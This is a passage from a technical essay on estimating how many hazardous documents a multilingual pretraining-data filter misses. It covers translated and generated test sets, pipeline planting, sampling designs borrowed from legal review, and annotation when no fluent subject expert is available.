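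The second case is likely to be common, because different classifiers often misclassify the same documents. If the developer used the hazard filter itself as the English classifier, the check would mostly discard documents that the filter is likely to misclassify. The effect will tend to be largest in low-resource languages, where translation in both directions is worst and the check discards the most documents.

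Reporting recall with and without the discarded documents, and the number discarded in each language, would avoid most of the problem. A bilingual reader can then compare a sample of the discarded translations with their originals. JQL discarded only pages in the wrong language, a simpler rule that is much safer because it doesn't depend on how hard a page is to classify.

### How much translation quality matters

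Two studies of language models suggest that translation errors have little effect on average. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 61 model configurations on 315 harmful requests in ten languages. For each request in each language, they estimated how much harder it was to respond safely than expected from the request's difficulty in English and the language's general difficulty. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in these gaps. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) studied how much safety training reduces the usefulness of answers in different languages. They scored GPT-4o's translations of their test questions with automatic quality measures and found only small differences between languages, so they concluded that translation was an implausible explanation for the much larger differences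 in usefulness.

The automatic quality measures deserve some suspicion. Yoon and colleagues used two of them on six languages, and French ranked fifth on one and first on the other. Chua and colleagues measured how similar their translations were in meaning to the Singlish originals. Translations that experts had approved scored 73 in Malay but only 31 in Tamil. The Tamil experts were surely not that much worse, so the measure must work badly in Tamil, and a quality score is of little use as a check if it fails in the same languages as the filter.

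Zhang and colleagues also asked native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali to rate 945 translated requests, which avoids this problem, but these ratings had almost no correlation with the gaps either. The raters did, however, judge 40 translations poor or unintelligible and find significant problems in another 66, about 11% in total, although the collection had been described by its makers as natively translated. One translation turned "hot-wire a car" into "warm a car". Such errors were unusually common among the requests with the most extreme gaps.

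Both findings can be true, because a few badly translated items hardly affect a correlation, though they do affect recall. If a test set had the same share of poor or unintelligible translations, about 4%, and the filter missed all of those documents, measured recall would fall by about four points. If the filter also missed every document whose translation had significant problems, recall would fall by 11 points, which is more than the gap in the example of 500 documents.

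Hazard filters may also be more sensitive to translation errors than the models in these studies. A chatbot can often interpret a garbled question, but a keyword list can't match a term that the translator got wrong. But a long document gives a filter many chances to detect the subject, so one badly translated sentence may not matter. I know of no direct measurement of how translation errors affect a hazard filter's recall.

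A large drop in a language with good translators, such as Chinese, is probably real, but a drop of a few points in a language like Maltese could easily come from the translations. Someone should read the missed documents before attributing the smaller drop to the filter.

### Documents generated in the target language

A language model can also write test documents directly in the target language, much as Chen and colleagues did in English. These documents don't inherit English sentence patterns, and the prompt can specify a local setting, a particular kind of website or a mixture of languages. The test can give a result without an expert reading the documents, because each label comes from the instruction given to the model.

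That is also a weakness, because models don't always follow instructions. *SITO* asked language models to edit harmful messages so that they became harmless while keeping most of the words. When another model checked a first batch, it judged 38 of Google Gemini's 71 edited messages to be still harmful, compared with 4 of 90 from Anthropic's Claude. The author made the instructions more precise and had the messages rewritten. The same error could make the targets in a hazard test invalid. A model with safety training may write a vague text when asked for a detailed one, and the test would then count a miss when the filter keeps that harmless text.

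The model that writes the documents can affect recall as well. *SITO* breaks its results down by generator:

| Generator | Cases | Harmful cases caught | Harmless cases wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,191 | 93.6% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,087 | 89.5% | 2.3% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 54 | 67.9% | 7.7% |

The Qwen cases were a control, written by a model family not otherwise used in the study. The 67.9% is 19 of only 28 harmful cases, with a 95% confidence interval of 49% to 82%. All of the Qwen cases were in English, while the other two rows combine English with Ukrainian and mixed-language cases. Without the Qwen cases, the service's recall in English is about 89%, so the difference in language explains little of the gap.

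It isn't clear why the Qwen cases were harder. Qwen may write subtler messages, or the service may have had more exposure to text from the other model families. Changing the generator lowered recall by about 20 points, while no Ukrainian or mixed-language group fell below English. If a developer tested a filter on English documents from one model and Swahili documents from another, a difference of this size could be mistaken for an effect of language. It is safer to use the same generators for every language, report results for each generator separately, and include at least one generator that has no connection with the filter.

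None of this replaces text written by people. *SITO* reports that a planned set of human-written messages was dropped for lack of time, and that the headline recall may therefore be too high. The company that commissioned and paid for the study was working for the vendor of the service. The vendor provided free access and could correct factual errors in the manuscript, but had no editorial control, according to the paper. The unflattering Qwen result is some evidence that the study was independent.

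Generated text may be least reliable in the languages where developers most need it. A model that writes poor Maltese will produce poor test documents, and a developer without Maltese readers won't notice.

### Planting documents in the pipeline

All of these tests run the filter directly on documents. In a real pipeline, a web page first passes through software that extracts its text, detects its language and removes duplicates and poor writing. An error at any of these stages can stop the filter from working properly. To test the whole system, a developer can plant labelled documents among the raw web pages and trace what happens to each one.

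Suppose a developer plants 500 Basque target documents, formatted as ordinary web pages, and finds the following:

| Outcome | Documents |
|---|---|
| Text extraction kept only the page's menu | 10 |
| The quality filter removed the document as poor writing | 20 |
| The hazard filter removed the document | 400 |
| The language detector labelled it Spanish, and the hazard filter kept it | 40 |
| The language detector labelled it Basque, and the hazard filter kept it | 30 |

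The first 30 documents never reached the hazard filter, so they can't be used to measure its recall. Of the other 470, it removed 400, or 85%. Of the 70 it missed, 40 were missed because the pipeline applied the Spanish keyword list to Basque text. These 40 errors would not have appeared if the developer had tested the filter separately, with every document correctly labelled as Basque. To fix them, the developer needs a better language detector rather than a better hazard filter.

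The developer has to track the planted documents in a separate record, because a visible tag might influence the filter. Before training, the developer must remove any that pass the filter, or the test will add hazardous text to the data. Harmless documents, such as Basque pages about beekeeping, are enough to test the early stages of text extraction and language detection. Only the last stage needs documents the filter is meant to remove.

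Planting test pages in the pipeline makes their processing realistic, but it doesn't make the pages themselves realistic. If the 500 Basque pages are translations, 85% is the pipeline's recall on translations, and its recall on pages written by Basque speakers may be higher or lower.

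## Sampling the documents a filter keeps

Translated and generated test sets leave out pages that people originally wrote in the language. Those pages are already in the training collection, and a developer can find the filter's misses among them directly by reading some of the documents it kept. Suppose for now that the developer has a perfect annotator, who recognises every target and never mislabels a harmless document. The only remaining question is how many documents the annotator has to read.

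Labels on removed documents can't replace labels on a sample of kept documents, because of verification bias. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that labels on removed documents give no useful bound on the number of misses, because they would be the same whether none or all of the kept documents were targets.

### What a random sample finds

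The hypothetical filter from earlier removed 800 of 1,000 targets and kept 9,950,000 documents, of which 200 are misses. The simplest design is to draw kept documents at random and scale up the result:

estimated misses = documents kept × (misses found ÷ documents read)

A sample of 10,000 documents contains 0.2 misses on average, so most samples contain none.

| Misses found in 10,000 documents | How often this happens | Estimated misses | Estimated recall |
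|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 16% | 995 | 45% |
| 2 | 1.7% | 1,990 | 29% |

The true figures are 200 misses and 80% recall, but no sample of this size can produce an estimate close to either. The estimated number of misses is right on average, because a few large overestimates balance the many estimates of zero. Estimated recall averages about 90%, which is too high.

Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, found the same upward bias in a less extreme case. He calculated what would happen if reviewers read 100 of the 2,000 documents a search had retrieved and 100 of the 100,000 it had not. True recall was 25%, but the estimates averaged 31%. He also noted that people who evaluate their own system have a perverse incentive to read fewer documents, since a small sample is less likely to include a relevant document the search missed.

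### When the sample contains no misses

A sample without misses still limits how many there can be. If a share p of the kept documents are misses, the chance that n random documents include none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a random sample of n kept documents contains no hazardous ones, 3 ÷ n is a 95% upper bound on the hazardous share of all kept documents, because a higher share would produce such a sample less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a sample of 10,000, the bound is 3 in 10,000, or up to 2,985 misses across all the kept documents. The filter caught 800 hazardous documents, so its recall could be as low as 800 ÷ 3,785, or 21%.

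The same rule shows how many documents the annotator would have to read, without finding a miss, to establish a given level of recall. The table assumes the developer knows that the filter removed 800 targets.

| Recall of at least | Most misses allowed | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 800 | about 37,000 |
| 80% | 200 | about 149,000 |
| 90% | 89 | about 336,000 |
| 95% | 42 | about 709,000 |

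At one minute per document, 149,000 labels would take about 2,500 hours, and that is for one language.

In the 80% row, a filter with exactly 200 misses fails the test 95% of the time, because a sample of 149,000 documents contains three of those misses on average. To have an even chance of passing, the filter would need to have only about 46 misses, or a recall of about 95%. A developer who wants a fair chance of confirming 80% recall therefore needs either a filter with recall well above 80% or a larger sample in which a few misses are acceptable.

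A cleverer way of choosing documents can't remove most of this cost. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari imagine an audit that correctly passes a filter with no misses after reading T kept documents. They then hide m misses at random among the N kept documents. The chance that the audit reads any of them is at most m × T ÷ N. If T is small, the audit usually encounters exactly the same labels as before and wrongly passes the filter. It follows that:

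average T ≥ (1 − α − β) × N ÷ m

Here α is the accepted chance of passing a filter with m or more misses, and β is the accepted chance of failing a filter with none. With both set at 5%, ruling out more than 200 misses takes at least 45,000 labels on average in the example. The simple random sample needs about three times as many, so a better method could cut the number of labels by at most about two-thirds.

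This limit covers audits that use each label to decide which document to read next. It applies because the audit has to be reliable wherever the misses are. Any design that needs far fewer labels must assume something about where the misses are.

### Miss-rate tests in legal document review

Lawyers have long dealt with this problem, because each side in a US lawsuit may have to search its files and hand over the relevant documents. An elusion test checks a random sample of the documents the search left behind (the null set). According to the law firm Sidley, these samples typically contain 1,000 to 2,400 documents.

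In *O2COOL v. Deal Genius*, a case published by FindLaw, the null set contained 590,706 documents. Reviewers read 2,397 of them and found two that were relevant. Scaling up gives about 490 missed documents, with a 95% upper bound of about 1,550. That may be good enough for a court, which must weigh the cost of more searching against the value of the case. In the filter example, a sample of the same size from the 9,950,000 kept documents would probably contain no misses, and the upper bound would be about 12,500. Recall could then be as low as 6%.

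Sample sizes in this field are often reported with a misleading margin of error. As *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) explains, "a margin of error of 2%" is often an obscure way of describing a sample of about 2,400 documents. The margin applies to the share of documents that are relevant, and recall can be far less certain. In the example, 2% of 9,950,000 documents is 199,000, about a thousand times the number of misses.

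Relevant documents are also much more common in most lawsuits than hazardous ones are on the web. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari work through an audit of 100,000 sentences, of which a search selects 30,000. Annotators read 500 of the selected sentences and find 100 relevant ones, then read 300 of the rest and find none. With 95% confidence, recall is at least 85%. The 800 labels are enough to show this because the search found at least 4,983 relevant sentences, about 5% of the collection, and may have missed up to 853. But one relevant sentence among the 300 would have reduced this lower bound to 79%, and two would have reduced it to 75%.

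Legal reviewers usually estimate recall by drawing documents from the whole collection until they have about 400 relevant ones, then counting how many of these the search found. Dimm, in *Confirming Recall Adequacy With Unbiased Multi-Stage Acceptance Testing*, gives the number of documents to review as about 400 divided by the prevalence. At a prevalence of 0.01%, as in the filter example, that is four million documents.

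Dimm proposes a test in stages. To judge recall against a standard of 75%, reviewers first collect 25 relevant documents. They accept the search if it found 24 or more of these and reject it if it found 14 or fewer. If the number is in between, they continue to 50 documents, and then if necessary to 100, 200 and 400. Reviewers can judge an excellent or terrible search quickly, but finding even 25 relevant documents would still mean reading about 250,000 documents in the filter example.

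Dimm also warns that one borderline document can decide the result of a test that allows no misses. An annotator who has read thousands of harmless pages in a row may become less inclined to call anything a target, and judging that one document harmless can change a fail into a pass. Sampling from the whole collection and mixing the removed and kept documents together reduces this problem, because the annotator's drift then affects both.

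ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, a practitioners' article, warns that an elusion sample alone can overestimate recall, and recommends also sampling the documents that reviewers have read and rejected. In a two-stage hazard filter, the equivalent documents are those that the keyword list flagged and the classifier then cleared. They go into the training data, so the sample of kept documents has to include them.

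The other lesson is that a developer who finds misses and fixes the filter needs a fresh sample to test it again. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari point out that developers can't certify a filter with the same labels they used to improve it. Developers also can't keep reading documents until the result looks good and then stop. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, note that most rules for deciding when to stop one common kind of legal review have no valid statistical guarantee, and they provide rules that do.

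The choice of formula also matters when misses are this rare. Webber found that the interval then in common use, which assumes that estimates follow a bell curve, often fails to contain the true recall. He recommends a Bayesian interval, which combines the sample with a mild prior assumption about how common relevant documents are. This interval works well when the sample contains several hits. With no hits in 10,000 documents, however, the prior alone would lower the 95% upper bound in the filter example from the 2,985 misses given by the rule of three to about 1,900.

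### Stratified sampling

If the developer has some idea of where the misses are, the annotator can read more documents there. Stratified sampling divides the kept documents into groups, called strata, and takes a separate random sample from each. The estimate adds up the groups:

estimated misses = N₁ × (k₁ ÷ n₁) + N₂ × (k₂ ÷ n₂) + …

N is the number of documents in a group, n is the number the annotator reads, and k is the number of misses among those read. Multiplying k/n by N for each group corrects for reading a larger share of some groups than of others.

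Suppose a broad screen for biology picks out 100,000 of the kept documents, and these contain 180 of the 200 misses. The annotator reads 5,000 of them and finds about 9 misses, which scale up to 180. The annotator also reads 5,000 of the other 9,850,000 documents and almost certainly finds no misses. This gives an estimate of 180 misses and a recall of 82%, which is close to the truth and far better than a random sample of 10,000 could give.

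By the rule of three, finding no misses in 5,000 documents still allows about 5,900 misses in the large group. With the 180 added, the guaranteed recall is only 12%, compared with 21% from a random sample of 10,000 with no misses. The guarantee is weaker because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the documents that the screen marked as harmless, and only half of the labels went to them.

Kumar and Raj (2016), in *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources*, compare ways of dividing labels between groups. The best division gives each group a share proportional to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of its labels. When misses are rare, that standard deviation is roughly the square root of the miss rate. In the example, about 2,300 labels would go to the screened documents and 7,700 to the rest. The larger group gets most of the labels despite its tiny miss rate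 because any error in estimating that rate is multiplied by 9,850,000 documents.

The developer doesn't know these rates in advance, so Kumar and Raj estimate them from a small initial sample of each group. If this sample is too small, the division may be poor, and if it is large, it uses up labels that the better division would have allocated. With misses as rare as those in the example, the initial sample of the large group will contain none, and a naive calculation would then assign that group no more labels.

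### The proposal for the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report indicators of the accuracy of their automated content moderation but doesn't define accuracy. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024) argue that platforms should report precision and recall. In their data, a simple keyword filter was nearly 95% accurate but caught only a third of the toxic comments.

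Their method for estimating recall is a form of stratified sampling:

1. A classifier scores every comment that is still visible on the platform.
2. The platform sorts the comments by score and divides them into groups of equal size.
3. People label a small pilot sample from each group.
4. The platform uses the pilot results to divide the remaining labels, after adding one imaginary violation and one imaginary harmless comment to each group's results.
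5. The platform combines the groups with the formula above.

The imaginary comments in step 4 prevent the mistake of giving no more labels to a group whose pilot sample contained no violations.

In simulations with 1.7 million news-site comments, the best version needed up to half as many labels as random sampling. Wei and colleagues then labelled 400 comments for personal attacks in each of six Reddit communities. They calculated that stratifying would reduce the number of labels needed by 15% to 42%, even though they had trained the classifier on a different community. Estimated recall ranged from 10% in r/politics to 84% in r/legaladvice. These recall figures are upper limits because the researchers had no complete record of the deleted comments and counted every deleted comment as a personal attack.

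The method suits a hazard filter, but the numbers don't carry over because missed hazards are much rarer than personal attacks, which made up between 1.5% and 7% of the visible comments. Wei and colleagues also calculated how many labels random sampling needs to estimate the rate of rarer violations to within 20%. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, it needs 95,941 labels, enough to find about 96 violations. Finding that many misses at the rate of 1 in 50,000 would take about 4.8 million labels, or nearly half of all the kept documents. Even if the method halved that number, people would still have to read about 2.4 million documents, which is too many.

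### Importance sampling and adaptive sampling

Importance sampling takes the same idea further by giving every document its own chance of selection, usually based on a score. The estimate then gives less weight to documents that were more likely to be drawn:

estimated misses = (1 ÷ n) × Σ (yᵢ ÷ qᵢ)

Here n is the number of draws, qᵢ is the chance that any one draw picks document i, and yᵢ is 1 if document i is a miss and 0 if it isn't. With 10,000 draws and equal chances for every document, each miss found stands for 995 misses. A miss with ten times the average chance of being drawn stands for 99.5.

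Ideally, the sample would contain only misses, but drawing it would require already knowing which documents the filter missed. Adaptive sampling starts with a rough guess of where the misses are. The annotator labels a small batch, the software updates the guess, and the next batch comes mostly from where misses now seem most likely. Three studies report how many labels this saves.

*Low-Shot Validation* (Poms, Sarukkai and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for evaluating image classifiers on rare categories, which make up 0.1% of the images or less. The method starts with 10 labels and doubles the size of each new batch. After each batch, it recalibrates the classifier's scores by using the labels so far to estimate how likely an image with a given score is to be in the category. It then uses those probabilities to choose which images to label next. The method estimated F1, which combines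 recall with precision, as accurately as competing methods did, with up to ten times fewer labels.

Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, group documents or records with similar scores in a tree, so that a label in one group also informs the estimates for neighbouring groups. On a task of matching products between two online shops, where only about one pair in a thousand was a true match, random and ordinary stratified sampling had at least ten times the mean squared error of the importance-sampling methods. Their method was best or tied for best on six of seven datasets. Adapting the sampling helped little when the classifier's scores were accurate from the start, and random sampling did nearly as well as any other method when the two classes were about equally common.

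*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) combines the two approaches by dividing the data into groups and using importance sampling within each. The table gives the efficiency of each design compared with random sampling. A value of 2 means half the mean squared error for the same number of labels.

| Task | Share of errors | Labels | Stratified | Importance | Combined |
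|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.99% | 100 | 0.95 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
| Breast cancer diagnosis | 2.46% | 50 | 1.24 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| Credit default | 18.88% | 500 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.42 |
| Proprietary data | 0.44% | 500 | 2.57 | 4.18 | 6.32 |

The combined design did worse than importance sampling alone on a smaller set of digits, reaching 2.20 compared with 3.44. The breast cancer row is the most relevant to hazard filters in other languages, because there the scores predicted the errors poorly and importance sampling did slightly worse than random sampling. All these experiments measured a classifier's overall error rate, and the lowest rate, 0.44%, is more than 200 times the miss rate in the filter example.

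### When the scores carry no signal

All of these savings depend on misses scoring higher than other documents, which may not happen in a low-resource language. A biology screen trained mostly on English may give Maltese pages high scores because they contain Latin names or English phrases, and give a low score to a technical document in plain Maltese.

In the example with 10,000 labels, suppose the screen still picks out 100,000 documents but does no better than chance, so they contain only 2 of the 200 misses. The table gives the standard error of the estimated number of misses, which is roughly how far the estimate typically is from the true number, 200 in every case.

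| Labels spent on screened documents | Screen finds 180 of 200 misses | Screen finds 2 of 200 misses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (as in a random sample) | 446 | 446 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 466 |
| 2,300 | 183 | 503 |
| 5,000 | 207 | 625 |
| 9,000 | 446 | 1,397 |

With 9,000 labels on the screened documents, a useless screen triples the standard error, and the annotator would have to read almost ten times as many documents to make up for it. This happens because only 1,000 labels remain for the other 9,850,000 documents, so each miss found there counts as 9,850 misses. Importance sampling can be even worse, because some documents may have a very small chance of selection and therefore a very large weight.

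Using 1,000 labels on the screened documents looks like a sensible compromise. It achieves most of the possible gain if the screen works and loses almost nothing if it doesn't. Marchant and Rubinstein suggest something similar for importance sampling. They mix the score-based chances of selection with equal chances for all documents so that others can reuse the labels for different measures, but this also limits how large any weight can become.

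Bad scores make an estimate inefficient but not biased. Every design in the table gives 200 misses on average, even with the useless screen, and more labels bring the estimate closer to the truth. Wei and colleagues likewise explain that a poor classifier can waste labels but can't bias their result, because people make the final judgment and every group gets its proper weight.

The estimate is biased when some documents have no chance of being selected. If the annotator reads only the screened documents, the estimate will approach 180 misses when the screen works and 2 when it doesn't. In the second case, the developer would report a recall of 99.8% instead of 80%, and reading more of the same documents would only make the wrong answer look more certain. For the same reason, Marchant and Rubinstein's proof that their estimate approaches the true value requires every item that could affect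 that value to have a nonzero chance of being selected.

Poms and colleagues break this rule by drawing only from the images with the highest scores, widening the range with each batch. This may undersample the classifier's misses, but they accept the small bias because their estimates became much steadier in experiments. Their classifiers ranked most of the true examples near the top. A developer can't assume a filter will do the same when testing whether it recognises the subject in a given language.

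An unbiased estimate can also mislead. With 5,000 labels on each group and a screen that works, about 99 audits in 100 find no miss in the large group and report about 180 misses, while the other one finds a miss there and reports more than 2,000. The average is correct, but most developers will run only one audit. If that audit finds no miss in the large group, every label there is the same, so a margin of error calculated from the sample includes no uncertainty from that group. The rule of three avoids this mistake.

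Evaluators can test a screen on pages about ordinary biology before relying on it. Such pages are common enough that a random sample of a few thousand will contain plenty, and an ordinary Maltese speaker can recognise them without knowing anything about weapons. If the screen catches nearly all of them, that is some reason to expect it to catch hazardous pages too. This is still an assumption, since a hazardous document may look nothing like a school biology page, but the test is better than trusting the score without any check in the language.

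### Sampling from rich sources

Sampling from sources where technical writing is concentrated, such as journals, university theses and patents, also finds more misses per label. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 targets in the example come from these sources, and the filter removes 285 of them. If it keeps 15,000 documents from these sources, including the 15 misses, the annotator finds an average of one miss per 1,000 documents instead of one per 50,000. The annotator could also read all 15,000 and count the misses exactly.

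Recall in these sources is 95%. The other 700 targets are on ordinary web pages, where the filter removes 515, or 74%. A developer who assumed 95% recall across the whole collection would estimate 42 misses, but there are 200.

Testing a filter on journals, theses and patents will usually understate how much it misses in other kinds of text. Developers often train filters on scientific papers, as O'Brien and colleagues did, so a filter tends to work best on journals and theses. Many theses and articles in other languages also have an English abstract, which may be enough for an English keyword list to flag them. The filter has neither advantage with forum threads or scanned manuals. Many patents are translations of an application first written in another language, so they also share the weaknesses of a translated test set.

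Wei and colleagues face a similar choice about which content to count. A platform could report its recall on all visible content or only on posts that users have complained about. Violations are probably much more common among those posts, so fewer labels would be enough. But the result would cover only what users notice and report, and some users complain without good reason or out of malice.

Rich sources are still useful, for example as a stratum of their own. The developer counts the misses there, samples the rest of the web separately, and adds the two results. This improves the estimate without biasing it, but sampling the rest of the web takes as much work as before.

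Searching a thesis archive can also show that a filter is bad, because any misses found there count against the filter's recall on the whole collection. If the annotator had found 300 misses in the archive, overall recall could be at most 800 ÷ 1,100, or 73%, and the developer would know this without reading any ordinary web pages. Finding no misses in the archive would not show that the filter works well on the rest of the web.

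## Human labels when no expert reads the language

In most languages the developer won't have the perfect annotator that the sampling designs assume. A Maltese speaker with no training in biology may understand every sentence of a technical page without seeing why it matters, while a biologist who knows no Maltese can't read it.

### The shortage of qualified readers

The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) covers testing finished models for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. It calls native fluency "necessary but not sufficient" and recommends training more people who have both fluency and expertise in the hazard. Labelling training documents takes the same two skills. The Forum does not say how many such people there are in any country or language, so it is unclear how many qualified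 readers a language such as Swahili has, if any.

Fluent readers are easy to hire. *VoxSumm* (2026), a multilingual collection of spoken news, recruited three annotators per language on the freelance platform Upwork, checked each person's fluency with a short spoken introduction, and paid 45 dollars for a survey of 50 questions. Advanced training is much rarer among these workers. *mFACE* (2022), a study of automatic summaries, recruited 388 raters across 45 combinations of language and region, and only ten of them (2.58%) had a doctorate in any subject.

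Untrained speakers can also be unreliable judges of their own language. In *Towards High-Quality Machine Translation for Kokborok* (2026), three people rated 50 translations into Kokborok, a language of northeast India, from 1 to 5. The two with linguistic training had a kappa of 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. For the third, a native speaker without training, kappa was only 0.13. This was one person, who may have understood the sentences well but used the scale differently.

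### Security and legal limits

A developer who finds a qualified reader may still not be able to send them the documents. The Frontier Model Forum notes that US export controls on military and dual-use information, or similar laws elsewhere, may restrict who can handle hazardous test material across borders. It also warns that material can leak through translators, translation services and annotation platforms that have not been vetted to handle it. Freelance platforms are therefore a poor choice for labelling hazardous documents.

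These concerns are probably weaker for open-web pages than for unpublished test questions, since anyone could already find the pages. The labels may be more sensitive than the text, because a list of confirmed targets would save a malicious reader most of the work of searching, and a detailed definition of a target reveals which details experts consider important.

The risk also depends on how the developer chooses the documents. In the earlier example, someone who reads 10,000 random kept documents will probably see no misses. Most of the danger is in batches that a screen has flagged as suspicious, which the developer can reserve for vetted readers.

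Developers can run machine translation on their own secured machines instead of using an outside service. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) describes translation models from Meta that are small enough for this, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and that match or beat a general-purpose model with 70 billion. For human review, the Forum suggests working with government AI safety institutes, which could bring together native-speaking experts and provide secure facilities.

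### Three substitutes

If nobody available both has the subject expertise and reads the language, the developer can divide the labeling work in several ways. Each can cause a target document to be missed or another document to be wrongly labeled as a target.

| Method | How it can hide a target | How it can create a false target |
|---|---|---|
| An expert reads a machine translation | The translator loses the detail that makes the page a target | The translator turns an ordinary word into a technical one |
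| A fluent non-expert answers factual questions, and an expert turns the answers into a label | The reader overlooks an unfamiliar term, or no question covers the detail that matters | A harmless page produces the same answers as a target |
| The expert and the fluent reader discuss disputed documents | Both wrongly think the page is harmless, so they never discuss it | The expert misunderstands the reader's explanation of an ambiguous passage |

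### Experts reading machine translations

Beekeeping again serves as a harmless example. The Polish word "węza" means a sheet of wax on which bees build their comb. People often type Polish without its accents, and "weza" could also be a form of the word for snake. A translator that chooses "snake" could hide the subject of a short page on beekeeping. A page about "kolonie", which are children's holiday camps, might wrongly look relevant if the translator calls them "colonies".

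Translating into English is easier than translating out of it. Alastruey and colleagues report that models can often interpret rare languages that they can't write reliably. They say their system raises the number of languages that models understand "sufficiently well" from about 200 to more than 400. But part of their testing used Bible translations, which contain little technical vocabulary.

Research on searching foreign-language archives offers some evidence of what readers can recognise in translation. *Interactive Cross-Language Document Selection* (Oard, Gonzalo and colleagues, 2004) describes an earlier experiment in which one person who knew no German judged machine-translated German documents on 22 topics. Compared with the official judgments, this reader's selections had 99% precision and 86% recall. *iCLEF at Sheffield* (Sanderson and Bathie, 2002) likewise found that people judged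 the relevance of machine-translated French documents about as well as that of documents in their native English.

A precision of 99% would fall sharply on a random sample of web pages. If a third of the documents in the German experiment were relevant, the reader wrongly accepted about 0.4% of the irrelevant ones. At that rate, someone reading all the kept documents in the earlier example would wrongly flag about 43,000 of them while finding 172 of the 200 real misses.

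Another experiment found much lower recall. In *Noun phrase translations for Cross-Language Document Selection*, López-Ostenero, Gonzalo and colleagues asked eight Spanish speakers with little or no English to pick out relevant English documents. They reached 0.48 precision and 0.22 recall with full machine translations, and 0.47 precision and 0.34 recall with only the translated noun phrases, such as "birth control".

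These figures exaggerate how often the readers failed to recognise a relevant document. Each search had a time limit, and the organisers didn't expect anyone to finish a list of 50 documents, so the readers must have missed some documents because they never opened them. One participant had also misunderstood the task, and another had a bad internet connection. Still, the gain from showing less text suggests that an expert with thousands of clumsy translations to read may miss targets because reading them is slow. A list of phrases could allow a quick first pass, but it might leave out the instructions that distinguish a manual from a news story.

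Medical researchers have tested translation on more technical material. They often need data from clinical trials published in languages they don't read. In *Data extraction from machine-translated versus original language randomized trial reports*, Balk, Chung and colleagues (2013) used Google Translate on ten trials in each of five languages. Two fluent readers extracted data from each original, and their reconciled answers became the reference. Two researchers who did not know the language then extracted the same items from each translation.

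Readers of the translations were right more than half the time on 93% of the items for Spanish, 89% for both German and Japanese, 85% for French and 78% for Chinese. They did better on a trial's design than on its results. They were also more likely to overlook reported outcomes in a translated trial than in an English one, and the difference was statistically significant for German, Japanese and Spanish. An expert who overlooks a relevant passage in the same way will fail to identify a target.

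The readers could not tell when they were wrong. Across all the languages, their accuracy was between 76% and 79% regardless of their confidence in the translation. For Chinese, their accuracy was 88% when they had little confidence and 73% when they had more. Asking experts to flag only the translations that worry them is therefore unlikely to catch most of the errors.

Jackson, Kuriyama and colleagues (2019) got better results with a later version of the software in *The Accuracy of Google Translate for Abstracting Data From Non-English-Language Trials*. According to a journal digest in Science Codex, *Candida auris is a new drug-resistant fungus emerging globally*, they compared 6,370 data items from 45 trials in nine languages. Readers of the originals and readers of the translations agreed on 91% of the items, ranging from 85% to 97% by language. In an interview, *Google Translate Does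 a Good Job Abstracting Data From Non-English Trials*, Jackson attributed the differences to human error rather than the translations.

Better software may explain much of the improvement, but the readers also differed. Balk and colleagues note that their readers were not trained, or necessarily proficient, in the medical fields concerned, so they may have made more mistakes than specialists would. Neither study included a low-resource language.

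Both studies also predate translation by large language models, which is probably better. Medical reviewers already use it. For *Evidence for Electrocardiographic Patterns Identifying Acute Coronary Occlusion*, two of Anthropic's Claude models independently translated five papers, and the reviewers found no differences between the translations that would affect the data. This agreement suggests that random errors were few, but two models from the same company may make the same mistakes. A comparison with fluent readers on the scale of the earlier studies would be much stronger evidence.

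Reviewers also tend to check the translations of the studies they include, which is another case of verification bias. For *Implementation strategies for evidence-based management of type 2 diabetes*, reviewers used machine translation to read four non-English studies in full and included one, whose translation a native speaker then verified. In *Physical rehabilitation approaches for the recovery of function and mobility following stroke*, a Chinese speaker checked a random 10% of the data extracted from machine-translated papers and found no serious errors. The reviewers acknowledge that translation errors may have led them to exclude studies by mistake, but checking extracted data can't reveal wrongly excluded studies. Similarly, a developer who has a fluent reader confirm only the documents labelled as targets will miss any targets wrongly labelled as non-targets.

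Hidden targets distort recall only when the expert recognises different shares of the removed and missed targets. In the running example, an expert who recognises 86% of both the 800 removed targets and the 200 misses finds 688 and 172, so recall is still 80%. An expert who recognises 90% of the removed targets but only 60% of the misses finds 720 and 120, so recall appears to be 86%. The uneven case is more likely, because a page full of slang, dialect or spelling mistakes is hard for both the filter and the translator.

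### Fluent readers answering questions

A fluent reader can avoid translation errors, provided the expert asks only for things that anyone can see in the text. If the target is text that teaches beekeeping, the questions might be:

- Does the page explain how to do something, or only report that it happened?
- Does it give quantities, temperatures or times?
- Which tools, materials and living things does it name? Copy the words exactly.

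The expert then applies a fixed rule to the answers. A recipe for honey cake explains how to do something and gives quantities, but the list of materials shows that it isn't about keeping bees. The expert can also use the copied words to look up a local term that a translator might have gotten wrong. Broad questions like these reveal little about what the developer is looking for, although the reader still sees the document.

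The weak point is that the expert must think of the right questions in advance. An unusual document may matter for a reason no question covers, and the reader has no reason to mention it. Adding questions helps, but it makes every harmless page slower to read.

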